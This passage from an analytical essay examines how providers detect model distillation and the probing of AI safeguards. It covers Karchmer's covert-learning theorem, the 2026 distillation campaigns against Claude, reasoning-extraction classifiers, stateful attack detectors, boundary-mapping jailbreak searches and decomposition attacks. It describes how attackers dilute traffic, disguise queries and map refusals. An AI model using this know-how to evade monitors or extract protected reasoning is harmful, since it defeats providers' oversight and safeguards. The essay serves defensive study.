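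This works against artificial queries, but a rival who has a large collection of real photographs can send those instead. Oliynyk and colleagues write that many of the defences available in 2023 either "can be fooled" or work only under specific conditions. They add that detection alone does not protect a model, because the owner only learns that somebody is trying to steal it or has already done so. The two most common kinds of defence in their survey were monitors and output perturbation, in which the owner makes the answers slightly less accurate so that a model trained on them learns less.

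A rival can also dilute the evidence. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of ordinary queries and $p_1$ the distribution of extraction queries. If a share $q$ of an account's traffic serves the extraction, the detector sees the mixture

$$(1-q)\,p_0+q\,p_1,$$

which differs from ordinary traffic by only $q$ times as much as $p_1$ does. With one extraction query in ten, the difference is a tenth as large, and a statistical test typically needs about a hundred times as many queries to notice it. Dilution happens in practice. Anthropic found a reseller of access to Claude that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

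Natural traffic is also much harder to define for language models. A company that uses a model to sort its invoices sends thousands of nearly identical prompts that no human typed, and a detector built on PRADA's principle might well flag the company as an attacker.

### Karchmer's theorem

These weaknesses might only mean that nobody has found the right test yet. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) asked whether any test of the queries could be proven to work.

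Karchmer calls a defence observational if, roughly, it tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. The defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a defence can be complete by serving everybody or sound by serving nobody.

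Suppose the lender's honest clients send what amounts to a random sample of loan applications, and the defence serves only clients whose queries look like such a sample. A rival would then have to learn the formula from random examples, without choosing which applicants to ask about. Computer scientists believe this is infeasible for some kinds of formula, even if the copy only has to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), the standard definition of successful learning. Karchmer shows that, given this difficulty, a complete and sound defence would be provably secure against extraction.

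The main theorem rules out such a defence for a class of quite simple models:

If the subexponential Learning Parity with Noise assumption holds, no efficient observational defence that satisfies a basic form of completeness can also be sound for a model that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute.

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than $40,000 and, if so, whether their debts exceed $20,000. It has polynomial size if the number of questions in the whole tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. A defence is efficient if its computing time has the same kind of limit.

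The assumption concerns a puzzle about a secret string of $n$ bits, $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The solver receives many examples, each made up of random bits $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and one further bit,

$$b=a_1s_1+\dots+a_ns_n+e \pmod 2,$$

where $e$ is noise that is usually 0 but sometimes 1. The sum modulo 2, called a parity, shows only whether the total is odd or even.

Without the noise, each example is a linear equation, and slightly more than $n$ of them usually suffice to find the secret by adding and subtracting rows, much as Audit Expert does. With noise, every addition compounds the errors. If each example is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the sum of twenty examples is right with probability

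$$\tfrac12\left(1+0.8^{20}\right)\approx 0.506,$$

which is barely better than tossing a coin. The solver could try all $2^n$ possible secrets, but this takes far too long. The subexponential assumption holds that even an algorithm with $2^{n^c}$ steps would fail, for some constant $c$ greater than zero. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=1/2$, for instance, that would be $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$. Like most assumptions in cryptography, it is unproved.

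If the learning parity with noise assumption holds, nobody without the secret can efficiently tell the noisy examples from completely random bits. Covert learning, which Ran Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021, uses this to disguise a learner's queries. The learner wants answers to carefully chosen questions, but it uses noisy parities to make the queries it sends look like a random sample to anyone watching. It knows the secret, so it can use the pattern hidden in the queries to interpret the answers.

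Once such a disguise exists, the rest of the argument is short. Imagine a defence that serves honest clients 99 per cent of the time but serves the covert learner only half the time. Anyone could then run the defence on a set of queries to find out whether it was random or disguised, which the assumption says no efficient procedure can do. So any efficient defence must satisfy

$$P(\text{served}\mid\text{covert learner})\ge P(\text{served}\mid\text{honest client})-\text{a negligible amount}.$$

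If honest clients can query the model freely, the covert learner can too, and it can then copy the model. Karchmer proves that the attack needs no knowledge of how the defence works. The learner also chooses all its queries in advance, so it gains nothing from refusals, and a simulatable defence would not help.

A covert learner's queries differ from an honest sample, but no efficient test can detect the difference. This result is stronger than the earlier point about fragments that read exactly like an engineer's requests, where the two distributions were the same and so there was no evidence to detect.

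### What the theorem leaves open for language models

This does not prove that providers cannot detect the distillation of a language model. Karchmer's attack copies small decision trees, and learning a language model that writes whole programs is a very different problem. The disguise also depends on what honest traffic looks like. Karchmer extended covert learning to other distributions in which each input varies independently, but only for functions that depend on very few of their inputs. The words in a sentence are not independent, and a query disguised as random bits would look like gibberish in a chat window.

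The theorem also applies only to defences that examine queries alone. An observational defence in this sense ignores who pays for an account, where the traffic comes from and whether two accounts belong to the same person. The theorem does not cover an owner who reveals less in each answer. It also does not show that copying will take few queries, so a query budget might still stop a covert learner who needed more answers than the budget allowed.

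A covert learner needs cryptography because its questions would otherwise stand out, but a company that wants to copy a model's programming skill can simply send it programming problems, as Khilar's simulated campaigns did with mathematics. Those queries would look harmless even if Karchmer's assumption were false.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers.

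| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades that could guide another model's training | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding and the use of software tools | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

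Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic writes that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. But most of the evidence it lists for who was responsible comes from outside the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. An observational defence in Karchmer's sense would not have used the payment data.

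Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, which gave Anthropic an unusual chance to watch the campaign. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot's campaign was harder to detect as a single operation because it used several types of account and several routes to the model.

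These attributions may be correct, but outsiders cannot check them because the records are Anthropic's own. The company also competes with the developers it accuses, and it uses the findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google also complained of a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and that OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek had used disguised methods to copy American models.

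By the summer the numbers were much larger. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges from about 3,500 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, or about 470 a day if spread evenly over three months. A provider could detect such volumes without reading any prompts, but the same check would also flag its heaviest legitimate customers.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, also accused the three developers in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that these developers, together with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad), have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is itself legitimate, but allege that unauthorised distillation is the core of these companies'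 development strategy and that the Chinese government is probably aware of it.

Either the dates or the list of distilled models in the advisory must be wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the listed American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 itself had appeared early that year, and even if the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3, the two American models came out after the stated period.

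The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could manage. They also recommend that providers share information, because distillers spread their requests over several providers and resellers so that no single one sees the whole campaign. Finally, they suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, an old technique called output perturbation. But they report that distillers have sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller who noticed the change could discard the altered answers and move to another account, while an honest customer who was wrongly suspected might keep relying on them.

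China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The second point is true, and the Americans agree with it, but it does not address the fraudulent accounts.

The false accounts used to copy a model may matter more in law than the copying. A LawAI commentary argues that, under current law, distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim. Distillation often breaks a provider's terms of service, but calling every such breach theft would make the word meaningless. False identities and misrepresented credentials could support a civil or criminal claim. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*,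 wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they place new restrictions on AI models. This is reasonable, because the number of exchanges does not show how much a student model learned from them.

At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign, first seen in early July, that targeted the model's protected reasoning, the internal record it writes while working through a task. The operators manipulated their interactions with the model so that it reproduced this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

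### Why the harvest fell

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent, the most encouraging figure so far. If detection had achieved this, the reduction would be hard to reconcile with Khilar's results, in which small campaigns of harmless questions escaped every reliable detector.

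Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now "10 to 100 times lower". That figure doesn't seem to cover ordinary answers. Much of what Anthropic says MiniMax wanted in February, such as finished code and sequences of tool use, is visible in the model's output even when its reasoning is hidden.

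Reasoning is worth protecting because student models learn a lot from it. According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic trained one student model on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second 71.8 per cent.

How much protection this represents depends on what the student would have scored without Claude's help. If it would have scored 60 per cent, the summaries still gave it 11.8 of the 20.4 points it could have gained from the full reasoning, so a distiller who never saw the hidden reasoning would still get more than half the benefit. If it would have scored 70 per cent, the summaries gave it only 1.8 of 10.4 points.

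许 describes three layers of defence, which depend on detection to very different degrees.

The first limits what customers can do with the reasoning rather than trying to detect anyone. When a customer continues a conversation through Anthropic's programming interface, the customer's software can send back a block containing the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that newer models can use such a block only if nothing before it in the conversation has changed and it came from a model whose reasoning they are allowed to read. Otherwise the system drops the block or rejects the request. Distillers had been editing conversations to try repeatedly to extract the reasoning, and the rule prevents this.

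This layer is somewhat like a simulatable auditor. Its decision depends on which model produced the block and whether the customer changed the conversation. The customer already knows both, so they learn nothing new from a rejection. The layer also applies equally to honest and dishonest customers, so it needs no threshold for suspicion. This causes honest developers some inconvenience, because a program that updates the date in its opening instructions, or shortens old results to save space, may have to work differently.

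The second layer is a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts to draw out the reasoning. It apparently works very well, with a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but its task is easier than finding a distillation campaign among ordinary questions. Someone who tries to obtain a model's hidden reasoning has to ask for it in some form, so the request itself contains evidence that is absent from a programming problem a rival sends to train a student model. The low false positive rate therefore does not contradict Khilar or Karchmer.

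Accounts that repeatedly try to extract a model's reasoning now face stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but a developer who sends 100,000 harmless requests could also pay for up to 100 that were wrongly blocked.

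Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Bans that fast could greatly reduce how much each account obtains. At the average pace of the Alibaba accounts, two hours is enough for about 40 exchanges, compared with the 43,000 that each account eventually obtained. But only some bans came that quickly, and distillers replace the accounts they lose.

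The overall figure does not reveal how much each of these measures contributed. Suppose that restrictions remove a share $r$ of the harvest and detection removes a share $d$ of what is left. Then the remaining share is

$$(1-r)(1-d).$$

A fall of 90 per cent could mean that restrictions removed 80 per cent and detection removed half of the rest, or that restrictions removed half and detection removed 80 per cent of the rest. Detection could also have caused the whole fall.

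The measures probably also reinforce one another. By default, the rule against changing earlier parts of a conversation applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, so a distiller with older accounts could carry on as before. But each time Anthropic bans one of those accounts, the distiller has to replace it with a new one that is subject to the rule. Some of the reduction would then depend on both detection and restriction, so crediting it to either alone would be meaningless.

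Another difficulty is that Anthropic can measure only the extraction it knows about. If the data harvested by known distillers fell from 100 units to 5 while an undetected distiller kept harvesting 20, the measured fall would be 95 per cent, but the true fall, from 120 to 25, would be 79 per cent. The gap would be wider if known distillers had switched to less conspicuous methods. This is less of a problem for restrictions, because they also apply to distillers Anthropic has never identified.

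On this evidence, the October figure does not prove that monitors can now recognise extraction from ordinary queries, because the classifier recognises requests for reasoning that Anthropic hides, and the rule on conversations works without recognising anybody. Both measures depend on hiding the reasoning, which providers can do because customers can manage without it. Providers still have to show customers the answers they sell.

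Other providers may not turn distillers away as Anthropic did. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens, and that the company admits doing nothing would have been easier. It also warns that distillers can move to models with weaker protection, so they may take less data from Claude without collecting less overall.

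## Detecting attempts to map a model's abilities and refusals

A distiller who wants to switch to a less protected model first has to find one, usually by trying different models. Each answer or refusal reveals something about the safeguard.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose a safeguard gave every request a danger score from 0 to 1,000 and refused everything above a secret threshold. If a user could write a request with any score they liked, they would start at 500. A refusal would show that the threshold was below 500, so the user would try 250 next. Each answer halves the range, and after ten answers it is

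$$\frac{1{,}000}{2^{10}}\approx 1$$

point wide, or about a thousandth of the scale. A yes-or-no answer is worth at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the user is already 99 per cent sure of a refusal, the answer is worth 0.08 bits on average.

Real safeguards are much harder to map because requests differ in subject, detail, wording and context, and nobody can adjust their danger one point at a time. An adversary also usually wants to find a harmful request that the safeguard mistakenly accepts. These mistakes can be anywhere, so halving a range does not help find them.

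A refusal reveals less when it follows a published rule than when it depends on a secret threshold. In 2026 Anthropic listed the cybersecurity requests that the classifiers guarding its Fable 5 model are meant to block. Ransomware is on the list, so a user who asks for it learns nothing from the refusal. Anthropic classes other requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as low-risk. It expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction, and the list does not show which. A classifier trained on examples decides each case, so a refusal reveals something about the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks.

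The published rule resembles a simulatable auditor in that users can predict the refusals. This comparison follows from the definitions, though none of the developers or researchers cited here draws it, and it has limits. A database administrator can safely publish an auditor's rule because the secret is the data. Publishing a classifier would let users predict every refusal, but an adversary could also search for its mistakes on their own computer, where the provider would see none of the attempts.

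Anthropic leaves a "safety margin" by blocking some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An adversary who finds the line between blocked and allowed requests then learns mostly which harmless requests get through. The margin also denies honest users some answers, and it does not prevent mistakes elsewhere.

### Detectors for image classifiers

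Researchers first built detectors for this kind of probing to protect image classifiers. An attacker wants to alter a photograph enough that the classifier mislabels it, but not enough for a person to notice. An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier can submit thousands of slightly different versions and use the labels to work out where one category ends and another begins.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, made use of the fact that these versions closely resemble one another. Their detector stores each client's recent queries as vectors, with similar images close together. For a new image with vector $v$, it finds the 50 nearest vectors from the same client, $v_1,\dots,v_{50}$, and flags the image if their average distance is below a threshold $\delta$:

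$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\lVert v-v_j\rVert<\delta.$$

They chose $\delta$ so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of a standard collection of ordinary images. The provider cancels an account after each detection, so an attacker loses one account per detection. Two standard attacks always succeeded, but one caused 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. Both attacks caused one detection for every 51 queries. That is about as often as the design allows, since the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears the client's history after each detection.

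Chen and colleagues also suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning the client, so that the attacker cannot tell which query led to the ban.

A year later, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) proposed a detector that does not depend on accounts. Blacklight rounds an image's pixel values and converts every short run of consecutive values into a hash, a code that is practically impossible to reverse. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. A small change to the image leaves most of the fingerprint intact, so Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored query's, whoever sent it. The table compares the two detectors against five attacks on a classifier of small images.

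| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Average queries before first detection | 52–54 | 2–28 |
| Share of attack queries detected | 1.0–1.8% | 68.8–99.6% |
| Attacks that succeeded despite detection | 78–100% | 0% |

The third row is a little unfair to the older detector, which can flag at most about 2 per cent of queries (one in 51) and relies on bans to stop the attacker. But an attacker with enough accounts can keep going despite bans. Rejecting most of the attack's queries stops its progress whichever account they come from, and a false positive means only one rejected picture for an honest user.

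Later attacks designed to avoid such detectors have got past several of them, including Blacklight, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

These detectors would also be hard to adapt to text. An altered photograph must stay close to the original to escape notice, so the attacker's queries resemble one another. Two requests for the same forbidden answer, however, may share no words. A monitor for a language model can instead compare meanings, as Brown and colleagues' monitor did when it caught jailbreak variants reused across accounts, or it can count failed attempts.

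### Counting failed attempts

If a model withstands 99.9 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of withstanding a thousand in a row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that account for this by giving automated attackers a set number of attempts. The model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. If a provider stopped the attacker after 20 attempts, the model in the example would have a 98 per cent chance of withstanding them all.

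Red-teaming results suggest that providers often have far more than 20 attempts in which to notice an attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports tests in which people tried to get past three versions of Anthropic's classifiers. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the oldest version, or one per 53,000. They found two in 226,000 and five in 569,000 for the two newer versions, or about one per 113,000 each. These rates are rough because there were so few successes, and the other queries may not all have been flagged, since testers also send harmless requests to learn how a system behaves.

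In an earlier public challenge, described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. The last question alone took them at least three hours. An adversary who has found one gap may therefore keep failing, and leaving evidence, for some time.

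Honest users are rarely flagged many times. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic. If flags fell on users at random, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have about a one in 5,800 chance of getting five or more. In practice, flags are concentrated among people whose work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security testers, so repeated flags are weaker evidence against them.

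OpenAI's guidance for developers says that if an organisation repeatedly sends GPT-5 requests that a classifier rates as high-risk, the company returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. This may be too slow to stop someone mapping refusals, since 33 hours of work, a figure from tests of another company's safeguards, fits into a week. However, OpenAI can block individual users sooner if it is highly confident of a violation.

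OpenAI recommends that companies include a stable identifier for the customer with each request. Without one, a single customer's hundred failures are recorded only under the business, which may have thousands of honest customers. The business could then lose access because of one person, or the failures could go unnoticed among its other traffic.

Anthropic runs classifiers on stored conversations to find successful and attempted jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that these offline classifiers can perform better than those that block requests in real time, because they can use more computation and nobody is waiting for an answer. They cannot stop a harmful answer as the model gives it, but that matters less for boundary mapping, which takes many hours, than for a single dangerous request.

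An automated search produces even more evidence. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that one search took 660,000 queries and triggered so many flags that many providers would have banned the accounts involved. The paper concludes that defences that examine one interaction at a time are unlikely to prevent such searches entirely, but that monitoring requests in batches may detect them.

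A system can also handle a user's new requests differently if past attempts have raised suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company considers higher-risk, along with monitoring that uses more context. What such a user had learned about the old boundary would then be partly out of date. But a user who noticed the model refusing more might guess that OpenAI had flagged the account.

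*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a monitor that watches a whole stream of prompts. Once it raises an alarm, every later prompt in the stream gets stricter review, even after the suspicious prompts have dropped out of the monitor's memory, so an adversary gains nothing by waiting. If several people share the stream, honest users' prompts also get the stricter review.

### When there are no failures to count

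This kind of detection depends on the adversary searching for jailbreaks on the provider's system, where the provider can record failed attempts. Someone who gets a working jailbreak from a public forum or black market may succeed on the first attempt. Anthropic considers publicly known jailbreaks the most important threat. In 2025 it expected highly effective ones to be available on at most 10–20% of days. It pays outside firms to watch forums and markets for jailbreaks, and offers up to $26,000 to people who report them.

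An adversary can also develop an attack on a different model and hope that it works on the intended target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot catch attacks prepared entirely offline, because it receives no sequence of similar queries. Another provider may then hold any record of the failed attempts.

Sometimes the provider fails to keep evidence of probing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. The absence of flags from those platforms was therefore no evidence of good behaviour, and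 investigators would have had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out whether anyone had probed the models. The lapse itself does not show that anyone did.

### Mapping what a model can do

Someone who wants to know what a model can do, rather than what it will refuse, may not trigger any refusals. They can give it harder and harder programming problems and note where it starts to make mistakes. A company choosing a model for its engineers does the same, as does a student who is curious how capable the model is.

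Developers even publish such maps. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often the model could turn known flaws in a browser's software into working attacks, using a public benchmark of 41 flaws with five attempts at each. It also includes results from SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the model's knowledge of biology. An adversary can read these results without querying the model, and may then need to test only the task they have in mind.

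When monitoring does flag ability tests, it can flag the wrong people. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6 per cent of one published set of questions about hazardous knowledge and 72.3 per cent of another, including cases where they blocked the model's answer rather than the question. A university researcher who ran a hundred questions from the second set would be blocked about 72 times, and could look more suspicious than an adversary who asked five careful questions.

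The order of the questions might help distinguish a benchmark run from an attempt to map refusals. A benchmark program usually sends a fixed list regardless of the answers, while someone mapping refusals chooses each request based on the last answer. But curious people also ask follow-up questions, and an adversary can run a public benchmark unchanged.

Knowing who is asking would help more. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk security skills differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A provider that arranges access in advance for a tester such as SecureBio knows what the traffic is for. Most students, journalists and independent researchers have no such arrangement, so the lack of one is weak evidence of harmful intent.

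Attempts to hide one's location or purpose may be a further signal. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports five cases in which users got round regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Honest people do both too, for instance because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their country or their employer's research is confidential. Suppose that one in a thousand people who test a model systematically is preparing to misuse it, and that half of those people hide their location, compared with a tenth of the others. Only about one in 200 of the testers who hide their location would be preparing misuse.

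People's actions after the tests often reveal more about their purpose than the tests do. The later distillation campaign made it much clearer why a developer had tried over twelve thousand techniques on Claude, but by then the developer had already finished mapping Claude's abilities and refusals.

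## False alarms, privacy and what to do about a suspect

A provider that wants to stop an adversary early has to act on weaker evidence. Since nearly all users are honest, most of the people it then suspects will be honest too.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Brown and colleagues' monitor raised about 400 false alarms among 27,200 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent. One person spending five minutes on each could check them in about four working days. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 1.47 million false alarms a day and would need more than 15,000 people to check them.

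Nearly all of those checks would find nothing. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, or 1,000 a day, and that the monitor flags 700 of them. The figure of 700 is generous, because Brown and colleagues counted a whole campaign as caught after a single denial. Even so, only about one flag in 2,100 would be correct. If false alarms were random, an honest user who had ten conversations a day would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a month. Anthropic gives a false-alarm limit of 0.1 per cent for its classifier against reasoning extraction. Even at that rate, the classifier would raise 100,000 false alarms a day if it covered all traffic.

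A second, slower review can remove most of these. Suppose it upholds 90 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. The ratio of harmful to harmless conversations among the remaining flags is then

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{0.70}{0.0147}\times\frac{0.90}{0.01}\approx\frac{1}{23},$$

or 630 harmful conversations to 14,700 harmless ones. About 160 people could check these by hand.

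The second review achieves this only if it does not repeat the monitor's mistakes. A similar model reading the same text might clear only half the false alarms, leaving 735,000. Brown and colleagues' figure of 1.47 per cent already includes a review of this kind, because a language model examines suspicious clusters before the system refuses anything. A further review would probably need new evidence, such as billing records or the customer's line of work.

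A provider can also wait for more evidence. For a campaign that continues week after week, Khilar gives the average time that the best possible test needs as about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}\text{ weeks},$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and $D$ measures how much a campaign changes the distribution of the monitor's weekly score. If $D=0.5$, a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm requires about nine weeks, and a 0.01 per cent chance about eighteen. Doubling the wait makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, but a short campaign would be over long before then.

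Honest people are more likely to be wrongly flagged when their conversations resemble misuse. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that a scam detector wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of ordinary dialogues but 6.6 per cent (5 of 76) of harmless conversations written to resemble the start of a scam. The paper describes 6.6 per cent as a realistic upper bound, although the margin of error it reports extends to 14.5 per cent. A provider that measures false alarms only on ordinary traffic will probably underestimate how often it wrongly flags people such as security engineers.

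### One history for each user or one for everybody

The administrator of a statistical database has to decide whether the auditor should keep a separate history for each user or one for everyone. Audit Expert protected three salaries by refusing the last of three totals. With separate histories, three users can each get one of the totals, then share their answers and work out every salary.

*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) studies AI systems that look up information in a document store shared by several customers. It proves that one user with $kn$ queries could learn anything that $k$ colluding accounts can learn with $n$ queries each. An administrator who expects an adversary to have 100 accounts should therefore plan for one user with 100 times the normal query allowance. With privacy budgets, which limit how much each party can learn, the combined limit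 for colluding parties can be larger than the sum of their budgets. *Cookie Monster* (2024), which describes a system that limits what advertisers can learn from people's devices, gives a limit of twice the sum when colluding advertisers' queries draw on one another's public data.

If all users share one query history, the auditor refuses the third salary total no matter who asks for it. But each answer also restricts what everyone else can ask, so refusals accumulate. One user who asked for the eleven pairs in the college example would prevent everyone else from getting the overall total.

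Someone could also exhaust a shared budget deliberately. *Big Bird* (2025), a design for managing privacy budgets across websites that do not trust one another, treats the use of fake identities to do this as a denial-of-service attack and defends against it with quotas on spending. Separate budgets would not solve the problem, because the paper shows that they are unsound even when nobody colludes.

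An AI provider that keeps a separate history for each account can't see a campaign spread over many accounts. With a shared history, though, it might refuse a chemistry student's question because strangers asked related ones the week before. A few people could also make a subject unavailable to everyone by asking suspicious questions about it. Per-account quotas would help only if new accounts were hard to get.

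The provider could instead merge the histories of accounts that share an employer, a payment method or a device. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* tests defences against an adversary who also has accounts that the provider cannot link. The experiments used 91 harmful tasks that required 365 pieces of functionality, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Each defence could block at most 1 per cent of these harmless requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences stopped the attacks within these limits, even though one had exact information about the functionality each request would provide. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

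The limits explain much of this. A task needed four pieces on average. If a defence cannot distinguish the adversary's requests from honest ones and may block only 1 per cent of the honest ones, it will also block about 1 per cent of the adversary's. All four pieces then get through with probability $0.99^4$, or about 96 per cent.

According to the paper, a provider can also do better if honest customers who need this functionality return under recognisable accounts while the adversary uses new ones. The provider can then be stricter with new accounts, though this means refusing honest new customers more often. It loses this advantage if the adversary can keep retrying and learn from the refusals.

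### Keeping a history without reading it

Every stateful monitor needs a record of past queries, but some business customers have contracts for "zero data retention", under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it introduced 30-day retention for this class of model, which affected these customers too. One reason Anthropic gives is that "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the records are also meant to reduce false positives, which could benefit honest users. Forrester also warns that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility" because of a White House order issued around the same time. But as Forrester describes it, the order concerns companies voluntarily sharing models with the government, not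 customers' conversations.

Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement less than three months after the release, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic offers zero retention only to eligible customers and for a limited time, as a transition to a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. That system will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, its own system, which is meant to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts or answers.

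Keeping each customer's data in a separate cloud could bring back the weakness of separate histories, unless the monitor can still compare conversations from different customers. With a 30-day retention limit, the provider also couldn't reread all the conversations behind a nine-week test like the one in Khilar's formula, but it could store the weekly scores and delete the text.

Anthropic's Clio, which found coordinated accounts by clustering conversations, was also an early attempt to study usage without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues gave it four layers of privacy protection:

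1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model writes a description of each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in Clio's final output. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to rich text, so their evidence comes from tests rather than a proof. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fifty conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. That minimum protects small groups of honest users, but it would also hide a campaign of forty conversations. Brown and colleagues'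 monitor does not have this limitation, but it offers less privacy because it stores suspicious requests from individual sessions and passes them to a language model.

Cryptography can go further in databases. Woodruff and Staddon (2004), in *Private Inference Control*, proposed a way for a server to block dangerous combinations of queries without learning what the queries are. Jagannathan and Wright, in *Private Inference Control For Aggregate Database Queries*, extended this to sums and averages in 2007. Their basic rule is that a user may not include the same record in two queries. One version works roughly as follows:

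1. The user encrypts the numbers of the records they want and sends them to the server. The encryption lets the server do arithmetic on the numbers without reading them.
2. The server subtracts each earlier record number from each new one, multiplies the difference by a random secret, and returns the encrypted result.
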